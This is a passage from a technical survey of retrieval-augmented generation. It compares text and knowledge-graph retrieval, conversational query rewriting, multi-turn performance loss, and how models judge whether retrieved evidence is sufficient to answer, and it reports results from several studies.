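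Triples can lose exceptions too. The triple (shop, refund period, 30 days) leaves out the exception for sale items unless the graph's format has a field for conditions.

### Building a graph

People curate some graphs by hand, as Wikidata's volunteers do. Curators can check each fact before adding it, but the work is slow, and a public graph will not contain a shop's refund policy. A language model can instead read each passage and list the entities and relations in it. From "Dahl published *Matilda* in 1988", it might extract (Dahl, wrote, *Matilda*) and drop the year.

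Extraction misses many entities. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, build graphs from the texts behind two question sets, and only about 66% of the correct answer entities appeared in the graphs. The model also extracts some triples wrongly. *Less is More* (2025) describes a filter that uses a second model to score each triple's reliability and discards triples below a threshold. A stricter threshold removes more errors but also more correct facts.

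The builder must then merge different names for the same thing, a step called entity resolution. If one passage says "Roald Dahl" and another says "Dahl", the graph treats them as two separate authors until the builder merges them. *Less is More* argues that without this step, facts from different passages never connect, so searching the graph selects the same isolated facts as an ordinary retriever would. Merging too freely is also harmful. If the builder matches "Dahl" in an article about Sophie Dahl, Roald's granddaughter and also an author, to Roald's entry, the graph will credit him with her books.

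### Searching a graph

A search begins with entity linking, which matches names in the question to entities in the graph. The simplest method then collects the k-hop subgraph around those entities, but the system still has to choose among the many facts in it.

HippoRAG ranks them by spreading scores along the links. It uses personalised PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. Each entity passes part of its score to its neighbours in equal shares, and the rest returns to the entities named in the question. If half returns each time, the score of entity $v$ settles at

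$$s(v)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,e(v)+\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{u\sim v}\frac{s(u)}{\deg(u)}$$

Here $e(v)$ is 1 for the entity in the question and 0 for all others, the sum runs over the neighbours $u$ of $v$, and $\deg(u)$ is the number of links that $u$ has. In the small book graph from the first section, a question about *The Witches* gives that book a score of 0.55 and Roald Dahl 0.32. *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* gets 0.057, *The BFG* 0.053, Fantasy 0.016 and *The Hobbit* 0.004. *Charlie* scores slightly higher than *The BFG* because some of the score it passes to Fantasy flows back. HippoRAG then uses the scores to rank passages, so the generator receives original text and the graph is used only to find it.

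GraphRAG is a Microsoft system, though many writers now use the name for graph-based RAG in general. As *TRIAGE* (2026) describes the system, an algorithm divides the graph into groups of closely linked entities, and a language model summarises each group. In global search, the retriever returns the summaries most relevant to the question. Local search starts from entities in the question and adds their neighbours and the summaries of small groups. A summary can cover material from hundreds of pages, but because a model wrote it, it may contain hallucinations, which the generator then receives as evidence.

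### How errors compound along a chain

Asking for the genre of another book by the author of *The Witches* requires three triples: one from the book to Dahl, one from Dahl to *Charlie*, and one from *Charlie* to Fantasy. If each extracted triple is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain is right with probability

$$0.9^3=0.729$$

or about 73% of the time. If entity linking also picks the right starting point 90% of the time, the figure drops to 66%. Real errors are not independent. A model that misreads one passage may get several triples wrong at once, and when errors bunch together like this, more chains survive intact than the calculation suggests.

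A false triple is more dangerous than a missing one. When a link is missing, the search fails and the system can detect the gap, but a false link lets the search finish, so the system gives a wrong reply that agrees with the graph.

### Which questions each source answers better

Han and colleagues compared text and graph retrieval. Every method used the same documents and encoder and returned ten results by default, and Llama-3.1-8B generated all the answers. Among the benchmarks, Natural Questions consists mostly of single-fact questions, while HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one passage. MultiHop-RAG contains questions about news articles, including comparisons, questions about the timing of events, and questions that the articles do not answer, for which the correct response is that the information is insufficient.

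The first two columns below give F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The other columns give the percentage of correct answers on three types of MultiHop-RAG question.

| Retrieval method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | Comparison | Timing | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text passages | 64.8 | 60.0 | 57.6 | 30.7 | 96.0 |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 22.6 | 18.7 | 98.7 |
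| Triples with source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 34.7 | 17.2 | 97.3 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 60.6 | 50.6 | 80.1 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.0 | 53.3 | 19.3 |
| HippoRAG2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 58.4 | 49.9 | 85.7 |

Text passages did best on questions about single facts, though GraphRAG's local search came close. Local search and HippoRAG2 were far better than text on questions about timing and slightly better on comparisons and HotpotQA. Global search did better still on timing and comparisons but much worse than text on HotpotQA. Triples with source text did worse than text passages on all three. Triples alone did badly on every type of question that had an answer. Missing entities explain only part of this, since about two thirds of HotpotQA's answers were in the graph but triples alone had an F1 of only 25.0 there.

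The last column matters most for hallucination. The model failed to indicate that the information was insufficient on four out of five unanswerable questions with GraphRAG's cluster summaries, compared with one in 25 with text passages. Broad summaries probably contain something related to almost any question, which makes an answer look possible. Triples alone scored highest here, perhaps because they contain so little information that the model usually declines to answer.

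Building the graph with a stronger model did not remove this weakness. In a separate comparison with the larger Llama-3.1-70B as generator, Han and colleagues rebuilt the graph for local search with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini. Overall accuracy on MultiHop-RAG rose from 71.2% to 75.1%, but accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 88.7% to 81.1%. Text retrieval scored 65.8% overall and 91.4% on unanswerable questions. A developer who compared only overall scores would choose the system that more often answers questions it should decline.

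Some retrieval methods may depend less on which builder produced the graph. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) tested CS-RAG on HotpotQA with graphs from three builders, and the method's F1 stayed between 68.0 and 69.8. One step in CS-RAG re-ranks triples by context, which removes those that are close to the right entities but have little to do with the question.

Xiang and colleagues object that tests like HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG are too simple to show what graphs can do. They give a typical question as who founded the company Kjaer Weis and where that person was born, which takes two lookups. Explaining why the company failed in a particular market would require connecting financial reports, competitors and regulation. They built a benchmark from medical guidelines and pre-twentieth-century novels, with four levels of difficulty ranging from looking up a fact to creative writing. The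 objection is fair, but most customers of a shop's chatbot ask simpler questions.

Broad questions about a whole collection may also favour graphs. Edge and colleagues, who developed GraphRAG, had reported that its global search beat text retrieval on such questions when a language model judged the answers. Han and colleagues used a similar judge on questions about specific people and events, and it consistently rated the text-based summaries more comprehensive and the global-search summaries more diverse. When they compared text retrieval with local search, however, swapping the order of the two summaries sometimes reversed which one the judge preferred.

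Text retrieval and graph retrieval often succeed on different questions. On MultiHop-RAG, 13.6% of questions were answered correctly only with GraphRAG's local search and 11.6% only with text retrieval. Always choosing the right method for each question would therefore give an accuracy of about 81%, compared with 69% for local search alone. With the larger generator, choosing a method by question type improved on the best single method by only 1.1%. Giving the model the results of both methods raised the improvement to 6.4%, but requires two searches per question.

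Graphs also take longer to build. Indexing the MultiHop-RAG articles took 135 seconds for text, 5,560 for GraphRAG and 7,702 for the triple-based graph. Searching was faster with GraphRAG than with text (1,249 seconds against 1,724), but the triple-based method took 14,434. On LoCoMo, a test of memory over long conversations, HippoRAG2 scored 0.525 against 0.511 for text, but used three and a half times as many tokens.

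### Graphs with missing facts

In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a graph lacks some of the facts around a question. They gave 13 systems the same 1,050 questions, each with a small graph that supported the answer, then removed about 30% of the links in different ways. One method removed links at random, another targeted links that touched the entity in the question but not the answer, and a third started with the links closest to the answer. They scored each system by F1 over its list of answers, which penalises both wrong answers and omitted ones.

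The table gives the change in F1 for six of the systems.

| System | F1 with full graph | Random links removed | Links near question removed | Links near answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaRev (trained on graphs) | 80.8 | −4.5 | +1.2 | −11.9 |
| NSM (trained on graphs) | 46.7 | −3.0 | +24.1 | −12.1 |
| KG-GPT (graph prompting) | 45.7 | −7.0 | −4.2 | −10.3 |
| GoG (search agent) | 81.7 | −12.1 | −2.3 | −19.8 |
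| Qwen2.5-7B (reads triples directly) | 85.3 | −11.1 | −3.0 | −21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (reads triples directly) | 90.0 | −6.7 | −1.2 | −17.0 |

Removing links near the answer hurt every system most, lowering scores by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Removing links near the question often made little difference, and it raised NSM's F1 from 46.7 to about 71. Wang and colleagues suggest that the removed links had been interfering with the systems' answers. Which facts a graph lacks therefore matters more than how many, and a developer with limited time should first add the facts that users ask for.

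Alternative routes to an answer seem to help when links are missing. For the four language models that read the triples directly, scores fell 26.7 points on the smallest graphs and 7.4 on the largest when links near the answer were lost. Scores fell about twice as much on questions with several correct answers as on those with one (30.2 points against 14.4), since each answer needs its own link. *Divide by Question, Conquer by Agent* (2025) also found that accuracy fell steadily as more of the paths supporting answers were removed.

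These scores may understate the problem for a chatbot that has to stick to its evidence. When retrieval fails, a language model can still give the expected answer from parametric knowledge. *TRIAGE* points out that the failure then looks exactly like a success.

*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) deletes important triples from a graph and has systems fill the gaps using Wikipedia text. It separately counts how many of the new triples match the deleted ones and how many have a source passage that supports them. Missing facts also cause problems when a system uses a graph to correct a draft.

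A system can answer wrongly even when its knowledge graph is good. *Mindful-RAG* (2024) examined errors on questions to be answered from Freebase, a large graph of general knowledge, and traced most of them to the language model's reasoning. Newer models reason much better, so that proportion has probably changed.

### Tracing a statement to its evidence

A user can read a retrieved passage and judge whether it supports a reply. A triple is quicker to compare with a single claim, but it contains no evidence that it is true, so the graph needs to record where each triple came from, ideally the exact passage. A cluster summary is the hardest to trace because one sentence may draw on dozens of triples.

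In a small graph, people can check the origin of every entry. In a 2026 preprint, Tao, Fenn and colleagues connected a counselling chatbot called C-Mind to a clinical graph of 354 nodes. According to Yesil Science's *Clinical knowledge graphs tame rogue therapy chatbots* (2026), a summary of the preprint, auditors could trace the origin of every node. The system directed 99.1% of 117 written cases to care that matched clinical guidelines. The model gave unsolicited clinical monologues on 9% of turns with the graph and on every turn without it. These tests used written cases and simulated patients and mainly measured whether the chatbot followed clinical rules, so they do not show how often its statements lacked support.

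### Keeping the source current

The chat reply that named Thierry Henry as Monaco's current manager would have been correct when Shuster and colleagues collected their copy of Wikipedia. A newer copy would have helped, but a better generator would not have, because the reply was faithful to its outdated source. Adding a date to the passage might also have helped by letting the model write that Henry managed Monaco as of that date.

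Updating documents is fairly simple. When a page changes, the system splits it again, computes vectors for the new passages and deletes the old ones. If it skips the deletion, both versions stay in the index, and the retriever may return the old one because it scores passages only by their similarity to the question. Unchanged pages keep their vectors, but changing the encoder requires recomputing every vector. The generator needs no retraining, as Lewis and colleagues' experiment with world leaders showed.

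In a graph, an editor can correct a fact by replacing one triple. This answers questions about the present but erases the past. A graph that dates its triples can answer both kinds of question:

| Subject | Relation | Object | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monaco | manager | Leonardo Jardim | June 2014 | October 2018 |
| Monaco | manager | Thierry Henry | October 2018 | January 2019 |
| Monaco | manager | Leonardo Jardim | January 2019 | December 2019 |

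For a question about time $t$, the system uses only triples with a start date on or before $t$ and an end date after $t$. Without the dates, the graph would list both men as manager and would not show who held the job when. *Don't Worry About Quality* tests missing dates, among other defects. A blank end date is also risky, because a triple that nobody has checked for years looks the same as one that is still true unless the graph records when someone last confirmed each fact.

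Extracted graphs are harder to update. When a page changes, the system has to find every triple that came from the old version, remove those that no other page supports, and extract new ones. In GraphRAG, it must also rewrite the summaries of the affected clusters. Rebuilding the whole graph avoids this bookkeeping, but in Han and colleagues' test, building a graph took 41 to 57 times as long as indexing the text.

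### When sources disagree

Suppose a library's website gives its closing time as eight o'clock, but a recent notice gives it as six. Both match a question about closing time, so a retriever may return either or both. A graph makes the conflict easy to detect if its developers specify that a library has only one closing time on a given day, because two different values for the same date then signal an error. With passages, the model has to detect the contradiction from the text.

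Developers can decide in advance which source takes priority when two conflict. It usually makes more sense to rank sources by who is responsible for the fact, and to use dates only to choose between versions from the same source, because a blog post from this morning may repeat last year's opening hours. If the conflict remains, the chatbot can report both answers and their sources.

Values that seem to conflict may both be correct. Eight o'clock may be the summer closing time and six the winter one, or the two times may belong to different branches. A system that deletes the older value would then remove a correct fact and, for example, tell visitors in July that the library closes two hours earlier than it does.

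## Turning a conversation into a search query

Suppose a user asks a football chatbot who managed Monaco at the end of 2018, and the chatbot answers Thierry Henry. The user asks whom he replaced, and the chatbot answers Leonardo Jardim. The user then asks, "and when did he leave?" The source may well contain the answer, but this last message doesn't include the name of a person or club to search for.

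Before it searches, the system has to work out who "he" is. The word probably refers to Jardim, the last man mentioned, who left in October 2018. If the system picks Henry instead, it will retrieve a passage about his departure in January 2019, and its reply will match that passage but be about the wrong man.

### Four ways to form the query

| Method | Query for the third message |
|---|---|
| Latest message | and when did he leave? |
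| All user messages joined | who managed Monaco at the end of 2018? who did he replace? and when did he leave? |
| Rewritten question | When did Leonardo Jardim leave Monaco? |
| Several searches | When did Leonardo Jardim leave Monaco? / Date Monaco replaced Jardim with Thierry Henry |

Searching with only the latest message can fail badly. Coelho, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* that, with BM25, this method put the right passage in the top ten for 4.0% of questions in TopiOCQA, a standard test whose conversations often change topic, and for 11.1% in QReCC, another standard test.

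Simply joining the user's messages is enough to add "Monaco" to the query, but Jardim's name is still missing because only the chatbot used it. Including the chatbot's replies would add his name, but also Henry's and any mistakes from earlier turns. A joined query also still contains old topics. If the user now asks about Monaco's stadium, most of the query will still be about managers.

Rewriting avoids both problems if it goes well. A language model reads the conversation and writes a question that a retriever can use without the rest of the conversation. In *MTRAG-UN*, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) compared this with using the latest message as the query, on 468 questions from conversations that annotators created. Rewriting raised recall, the share of relevant passages found in the top five results, from 25% to 38% for BGE, a dense retriever, and from 40% to 49% for Elser, a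 word-based retriever with learned weights. Elser did best of the four retrievers, but the annotators had used it when they created the conversations, which may have favoured it.

Rewriting helped most with questions that depend on earlier turns, raising Elser's recall from 39% to 52%. It also raised recall from 40% to 46% for questions that already made sense on their own, perhaps because the rewrites were more explicit.

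Later questions remain hard even after rewriting. In *MTRAG* (2025), an earlier benchmark of the same kind, Elser with rewriting reached 89% recall on opening questions and 47% on later ones. Unresolved references explain little of that drop, since recall was 48% on later questions that stood alone and 42% on those that did not. The drop may occur because people open with broad questions and then ask narrower ones.

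### How a rewriter works

A rewriter may have to collect the missing names from different turns. In an example from *Multi-Faceted Self-Consistent Preference Alignment for Query Rewriting in Conversational Search* (Cao, Li and Zhu, 2026), a user discussing the singer Cat Power asks when "the song" came out. The rewriter has to take the singer's name from the user's first question and the title, "Ruin", from the system's second answer.

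Early rewriters learned to imitate questions that people had rewritten by hand. Those questions were written to be readable and aren't always good queries, so newer rewriters learn from search results instead. Coelho and colleagues run the rewriter's query and reward the rewriter according to where the right passage ranks. The reward falls from 2 for first place to 1 for 10th, then from 1 to 0 between 11th and 100th. If only top results earned a reward, most attempts early in training would get zero and the model would learn little.

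Training greatly improved a small model's query rewriting. When Qwen3-4B rewrote questions from TopiOCQA, the right passage appeared in the top ten results for 5.7% of questions before training and 58.9% after. Some of the gain probably came from the model learning the required output format, which it often got wrong before training.

Meng and Ilvovsky (2026), in *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, got useful rewrites from a larger model, GPT-5.2, without training it, for a public contest that used *MTRAG*'s conversations. They measured retrieval with nDCG@5, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the first five results. On the development data, using the latest message as the query scored 0.351. The benchmark's own rewrites raised this to 0.394 and GPT-5.2's to 0.414, so the quality of the rewriter matters. Adding a second, word-based retriever raised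 the score further, to 0.467.

### When a rewrite goes wrong

In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, a user learns that the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly escaped from the police into a shoemaker's shop, then asks, "Did it say what happened in the shoemakers shop?" In the test's reference rewrite, "it" becomes a "Ned Kelly article", although nobody in the conversation had mentioned one. A search with that rewrite ranked the right passage only 79th. A model's rewrite also referred to such an article, and the right passage was not in the top 100 results.

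In that case the search at least failed. The Monaco example is worse because the query about Henry retrieves a good passage about Henry. The passage matches the query and the reply matches the passage, so a checker that looks only at those two matches will approve the answer. To catch the mistake, it would also have to check the conversation.

One safeguard is to keep the user's own words alongside the rewrite. Meng and Ilvovsky joined the user's latest message to the rewrite and used the result as the search query. This barely changed the retrieval score (0.4144 to 0.4150), but also giving the joined text to the model that writes the reply raised their combined score for reply quality and faithfulness from 0.581 to 0.592. They suggest that a rewrite alone can bias the reply towards the rewriter's interpretation.

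Sometimes the conversation doesn't settle what the user meant. Rosenthal and colleagues found that most models choose one plausible reading and answer based on that. When there are only two or three readings, their reference answers cover each one briefly and include a request for more information. For Monaco, the chatbot could say that Jardim left in October 2018 and Henry in January 2019, and ask which man the user meant.

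Rewriting can also make a good query worse. *MemUse* (2026) tested a chatbot that searches its past conversations with the same user. Replacing the user's message with one to three explicit questions lowered performance. The stored text was conversational, so the original message probably resembled it more closely than the explicit questions did. Multiple questions also had to share a fixed number of results.

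### Searching more than once

A system that sends several queries has to merge the results. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only the positions of a passage $d$ in the different rankings:

$$\text{score}(d)=\sum_{j}\frac{1}{k+\text{rank}_j(d)}$$

The constant $k$ limits how much a passage gains from ranking first in a single search. With $k=10$, a passage that ranks third and fourth in two searches scores 1/13 + 1/14 ≈ 0.148, while one that ranks first and fortieth scores 1/11 + 1/50 ≈ 0.111. One bad rewrite therefore affects the combined ranking less, provided the other rewrites rank the same better passages highly.

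In *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, Athanasiou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) sent five different rewrites to one retriever and merged the rankings with a variant of this method. Their system won the retrieval part of the contest with a score of 0.578, while Meng and Ilvovsky came third with 0.545. The winning system also used Elser, so the five rewrites may not fully explain the win.

Cao and colleagues instead joined three rewrites into one long query. In the Ned Kelly case, none of the three found the right passage alone, but the joined query ranked it 19th. Joining can also make a search fail when bad rewrites outweigh a good one. For 9.6% of the questions where the joined query failed, one of the three rewrites would have succeeded alone.

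All these systems write their queries before seeing any results. Coelho and colleagues instead trained a model to search, read the top five passages and then write a better query, up to five times. The model can resolve references in the user's message, reword the query, or write a pseudo-document, a short made-up passage that might answer the question. A pseudo-document often shares more words with the right passage than a question does. It may also contain false statements, which the user never sees but could still misdirect the search.

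Pseudo-documents helped only when the model had read some results first. On TopiOCQA, a model that wrote them from parametric knowledge alone scored 30.3 on nDCG@3 (here out of 100), below the 32.5 of an ordinary single rewrite. The full system, which read results first, scored 40.6. This may explain why Meng and Ilvovsky, whose system did not read results before rewriting, found that hypothetical passages made retrieval worse. When Coelho and colleagues replaced the passages their system read with ones from an unrelated query, its score fell to 25.3, so bad results at one step make the next search worse.

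The gain was mostly in how high the right passage ranked. The full system placed that passage in the top ten for 59.6% of questions, the same share as the best earlier rewriter, which searched once. It also used nearly all its steps on TopiOCQA, where 93% of questions led to a fifth search, compared with 4% on QReCC.

Small differences in wording can have delayed effects in systems that search repeatedly. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tested questions that people had reworded without changing the meaning. The systems' follow-up queries stayed close to the question at first but began to drift from it at the third search. Once the queries missed the evidence, the final answers were rarely correct.

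### Questions that arrive in pieces

The question "And when did he leave?" is complete once the system knows who "he" is. Users also spread a single question over several messages, and no rewriter can produce the full question until the last detail arrives.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow instructions spread over several messages, without retrieval. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems, into small pieces. One problem asks how long someone needs to make 60 snowballs at 20 an hour if two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before the person is ready for a snowball fight, and later messages give the numbers one at a time. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, with another model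 playing the user, the 15 models tested scored on average 39% lower than with the complete instructions.

When the models received all the reworded pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording did not cause the drop. In the conversations, they tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own wrong answers when the missing details arrived. Laban and colleagues call this getting lost in conversation.

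The researchers ran every task ten times to separate ability from consistency. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Conversation lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, so the models could often still do the task but did it much less dependably. Two messages were enough to cause the effect in the two models they tested for this.

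### The same test with retrieval

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, added a search at every turn. They used 750 questions from three standard sets, and each question requires combining several facts. A model split each question into clues, and people reviewed every set of clues. One question asks for the start date of the *Real Housewives* television series from the largest city in the state where the radio station WEKL transmits. In the split version, the user asks when a certain series started, then adds one at a time that it is a *Real Housewives* series, that it comes from a state's largest city, and that WEKL transmits in that state.

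Each question appeared in three forms:

- FULL gives the original question in one message.
- CONCAT gives all the clues as a list in one message.
- SHARDED gives one clue per message and searches after each.

In the SHARDED form, the system used either all the user's messages joined together or only the latest one as its search query. Handa and Azad did not test a query rewriter. They ran ten models with seven retrievers and without retrieval (the closed-book condition), five times per question, for a total of 1.5 million simulated conversations. Most of the models were open-weight, with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

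The study scores answers by F1 against the correct answer, so it measures whether they are correct, not whether the passages support them. The models were also allowed to answer from their own knowledge when the passages didn't help. The results can therefore reveal a cause of unsupported replies but not how often they occur. The scoring also favours conversations, because each one receives the score of its best answer, even if that answer came after a wrong one.

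Even so, F1 fell by 5.1 points, or 11.7%, when the search query was all the user's messages joined together, and by 7.1 points, or 16.3%, when it was only the latest message. Better models did not always lose less. With all messages joined, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores but lost 5.4 points, while Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7. On a subset of three models, the gap was nearly the same when a language model graded the answers and accepted different wording (3.8 points, against 4.1 for F1).

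### Splitting the loss in two

The CONCAT form makes it possible to separate the effect of rewording a question from the effect of spreading it over several turns:

$$\text{FULL}-\text{SHARDED}=(\text{FULL}-\text{CONCAT})+(\text{CONCAT}-\text{SHARDED})$$

The table gives both parts in F1 points for searches with all messages joined. A negative number is a gain.

| Retriever | FULL score | Lost to rewording | Lost to separate turns | Total loss | Total loss, latest message only |
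|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| Dense | 45.4 | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| RAPTOR | 46.4 | 8.1 | −2.2 | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| HippoRAG2 | 50.6 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| HippoRAG | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| ToG-2 | 44.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| LightRAG | 36.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Closed book | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | n/a |

Rewording lowered scores by an average of 5.8 points across the seven retrievers, and using separate turns then raised them by 0.6. Most of the loss therefore occurred before the conversation had a second turn, whereas Laban and colleagues found the reverse without retrieval. Handa and Azad call the loss from rewording "getting lost in translation".

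BM25's recall fell the most, from 45.6% in the top five with the original question to 18.6% with the same facts reworded as clues. BM25 matches words, and a clue like "I'm trying to find out when a certain series started" contains many that have nothing to do with the answer. Searching at each turn gave it more chances, and its recall recovered to 35.3% over a whole conversation. BM25 was also the only retriever that did better with just the latest message than with all the messages, perhaps because a shorter query contains less filler.

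Four of the seven retrievers search a knowledge graph, but a graph alone did not protect them from rewording. HippoRAG, ToG-2 and LightRAG lost little, and all three first have a language model extract names or keywords from the query, which removes the conversational filler. HippoRAG then spreads scores from those names through the graph, LightRAG matches keywords to entities and relations, and ToG-2 has a model choose which links to follow. HippoRAG2 compares the query's vector with whole facts, so the filler affects its search, and it lost about as much as the dense retriever. Extracting names resembles a simple form of rewriting, which suggests that a good rewriter would also recover some of the loss.

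### Finding the evidence is not enough

When the system used only the latest message as its search query, its searches over a whole conversation found 61.0% of the supporting passages, compared with 56.7% for a single search with the FULL question. Its answers were still worse. To see why, Handa and Azad took runs in which the query joined all the messages and selected the 54,876 pairs where both the FULL and SHARDED versions had retrieved every supporting passage. FULL scored 73.7 and SHARDED 62.1 on these pairs, which were about a quarter of the total and came mostly from the questions needing the fewest facts. The gap ranged from 4.0 points for Gemma-4-31B to 19.0 for Qwen3-14B.

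The *Real Housewives* conversation suggests one reason. After the second clue, the search returned passages about the New York and Atlanta series. The user hadn't yet said which city mattered, but the model mentioned both premiere dates and gave New York's, 4 March 2008, as its answer. The third clue contained no name, and the search returned the same five irrelevant passages as it had for the first clue. The fourth clue led to a passage placing WEKL in Georgia, and the model correctly answered 7 October 2008, the date of the Atlanta series.

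The final search results included no passage about the Atlanta series. In the study, the model receives the conversation so far and the latest passages, so earlier passages seem to reach it only through what it wrote about them. It probably took the date from its own second reply. If that reply had mentioned only New York, the model would have lost the evidence even though the search had found it. Keeping earlier passages in the prompt might reduce this loss, but it would make the prompt longer and add more irrelevant text. The conversation also received full marks despite the wrong date in the middle.

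Retrieval also made the results less consistent. With all messages joined, unreliability rose from 13.4 points for FULL to 19.7 for SHARDED, an increase of 47%, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. Without retrieval, unreliability did not change. Retrieval plausibly has this effect because a slight difference in wording or in an early reply can change what the next search returns. A developer who tries each test conversation once could easily miss such failures.

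### Restating earlier turns

If scattered information causes the loss, repeating it should help. Laban and colleagues tried this in two ways. RECAP adds a final message that restates everything the user has said, and SNOWBALL repeats all earlier details in every new message. GPT-4o without retrieval scored 93.0 with the full instruction and 59.1 in conversation. RECAP raised the conversation score to 76.6 and SNOWBALL raised it to 65.3. RECAP is hard to use in practice because the system doesn't know which message will be the last.

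Handa and Azad repeated the test with three models, using only the latest message, which now contained the restated clues, as the search query. With HippoRAG, LightRAG and ToG-2, RECAP recovered 92% to 123% of the loss and SNOWBALL 94% to 117%, so some systems did better than with the original question. With the other four retrievers, RECAP recovered only 7% to 39%. SNOWBALL recovered 38% to 49% for three of them, but BM25 did worse with it than with no restatement. A restatement made of conversational clues is still a poor query for a retriever that is sensitive to wording.

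Letting a model plan the search helped in a different way. Plan-on-Graph breaks the question into parts, explores the graph one link at a time and backtracks when the evidence looks insufficient. In a separate test with eight of the models, Plan-on-Graph scored only 2.0 points lower in conversation than on the original questions when it searched with all messages joined. But its score on the original questions was 33.4, about the same as BM25's, and it needed 47.5 model calls per conversation for retrieval, compared with 6.9 for ToG-2.

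## Deciding whether to answer and keeping the reply to the evidence

After a search, the system has to decide whether the results are enough to answer from. If they are, the model has to write a reply that makes no claims beyond them. Either step can go wrong even when the search is very good.

### When retrieved text is sufficient

Text can be closely related to a question without answering it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question that asks which famous laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage on what causes the error matches the question well but doesn't name the laboratory, whereas one that places the room at CERN answers the question.

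*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns this distinction into a definition. A question has sufficient context if there is an answer that is plausible given the information in the retrieved text. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, so a question about a birthplace needs a place. The model may combine facts from the text but may not supply a missing one. "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't establish where Bob was born, unless the text adds that all her children were born there. Ambiguous text is also insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish the country, because there is a Paris in Texas, but adding a sentence about Ali's train from Paris to Marseille would.

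A system can apply this definition during a conversation because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The definition also doesn't require the text to be true. The story about room 404 at CERN is a popular myth, but the passage containing it still counts as sufficient. Checking for sufficiency can therefore prevent unsupported replies, but not replies that are faithful to a false source.

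Language models are fairly good at judging whether retrieved text is sufficient to answer a question. Given instructions and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 questions with retrieved text. Searching the text for the correct answer matched on 81%, but a live system can't use that method because it doesn't have the correct answer. Insufficient text is common even in standard tests. The model rated the text insufficient for 55% of the questions in MuSiQue, a set that requires combining several facts.

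When the retrieved text is insufficient, the system has four options. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether they can return a coat and how soon the refund will arrive, and the retrieved page covers only returns. The chatbot can search again for refund times, ask how the customer paid, answer the part about returns and say that it found nothing on refund times, or decline to answer. Searching again is usually worth trying first, since it takes only a few seconds. Declining would withhold the answer about returns, which the page supports.

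### Wrong answers where the model could have abstained

Joren and colleagues gave five models the 115 questions that people had labelled. The table shows what the models did with the 52 questions whose text was insufficient to answer them. The last column gives the share of wrong answers on the other 63.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong with sufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 14.3% |
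| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 25.4% |

The models abstained on at least half of the 52 questions but also gave many wrong answers. The scoring compared replies with reference answers, so it measured whether they were correct. The correct answers in the first column went beyond the text, so the models must have guessed them or drawn on parametric knowledge. Each question changes these rates by about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

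Retrieved text can also lead a model to answer questions it would otherwise have declined. With retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. These figures appear to come from FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, where the retrieved text was sufficient to answer 77% of the questions. Much of the drop is therefore the intended effect of retrieval.

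Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no text and 66.1% when given insufficient text. These figures may not be comparable, because the first seems to cover a whole question set and the second only the questions for which the retrieved text was insufficient, which are probably harder.

*CLADE* (2026) isolates the effect by editing biomedical passages that name only a broad family when the question asks for a specific member. For example, a passage might mention "a beta blocker" when the question asks which drug. Models abstained 17.4 percentage points less often when the passage included the sentence naming the family than when the researchers had deleted it. When the models had to write the answer freely, none got the exact answer from a passage that named only the family. The partial clue was therefore worse than no clue, because it led models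 to answer more often without helping them answer correctly.

A system that declined whenever the text was insufficient would also withhold correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient text in their three larger question sets. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. For others, the text supplied part of what was needed and the model knew the rest. Declining these questions would therefore do a lot of harm to a chatbot that users judge by its accuracy, though none to one that may state only what its sources support.

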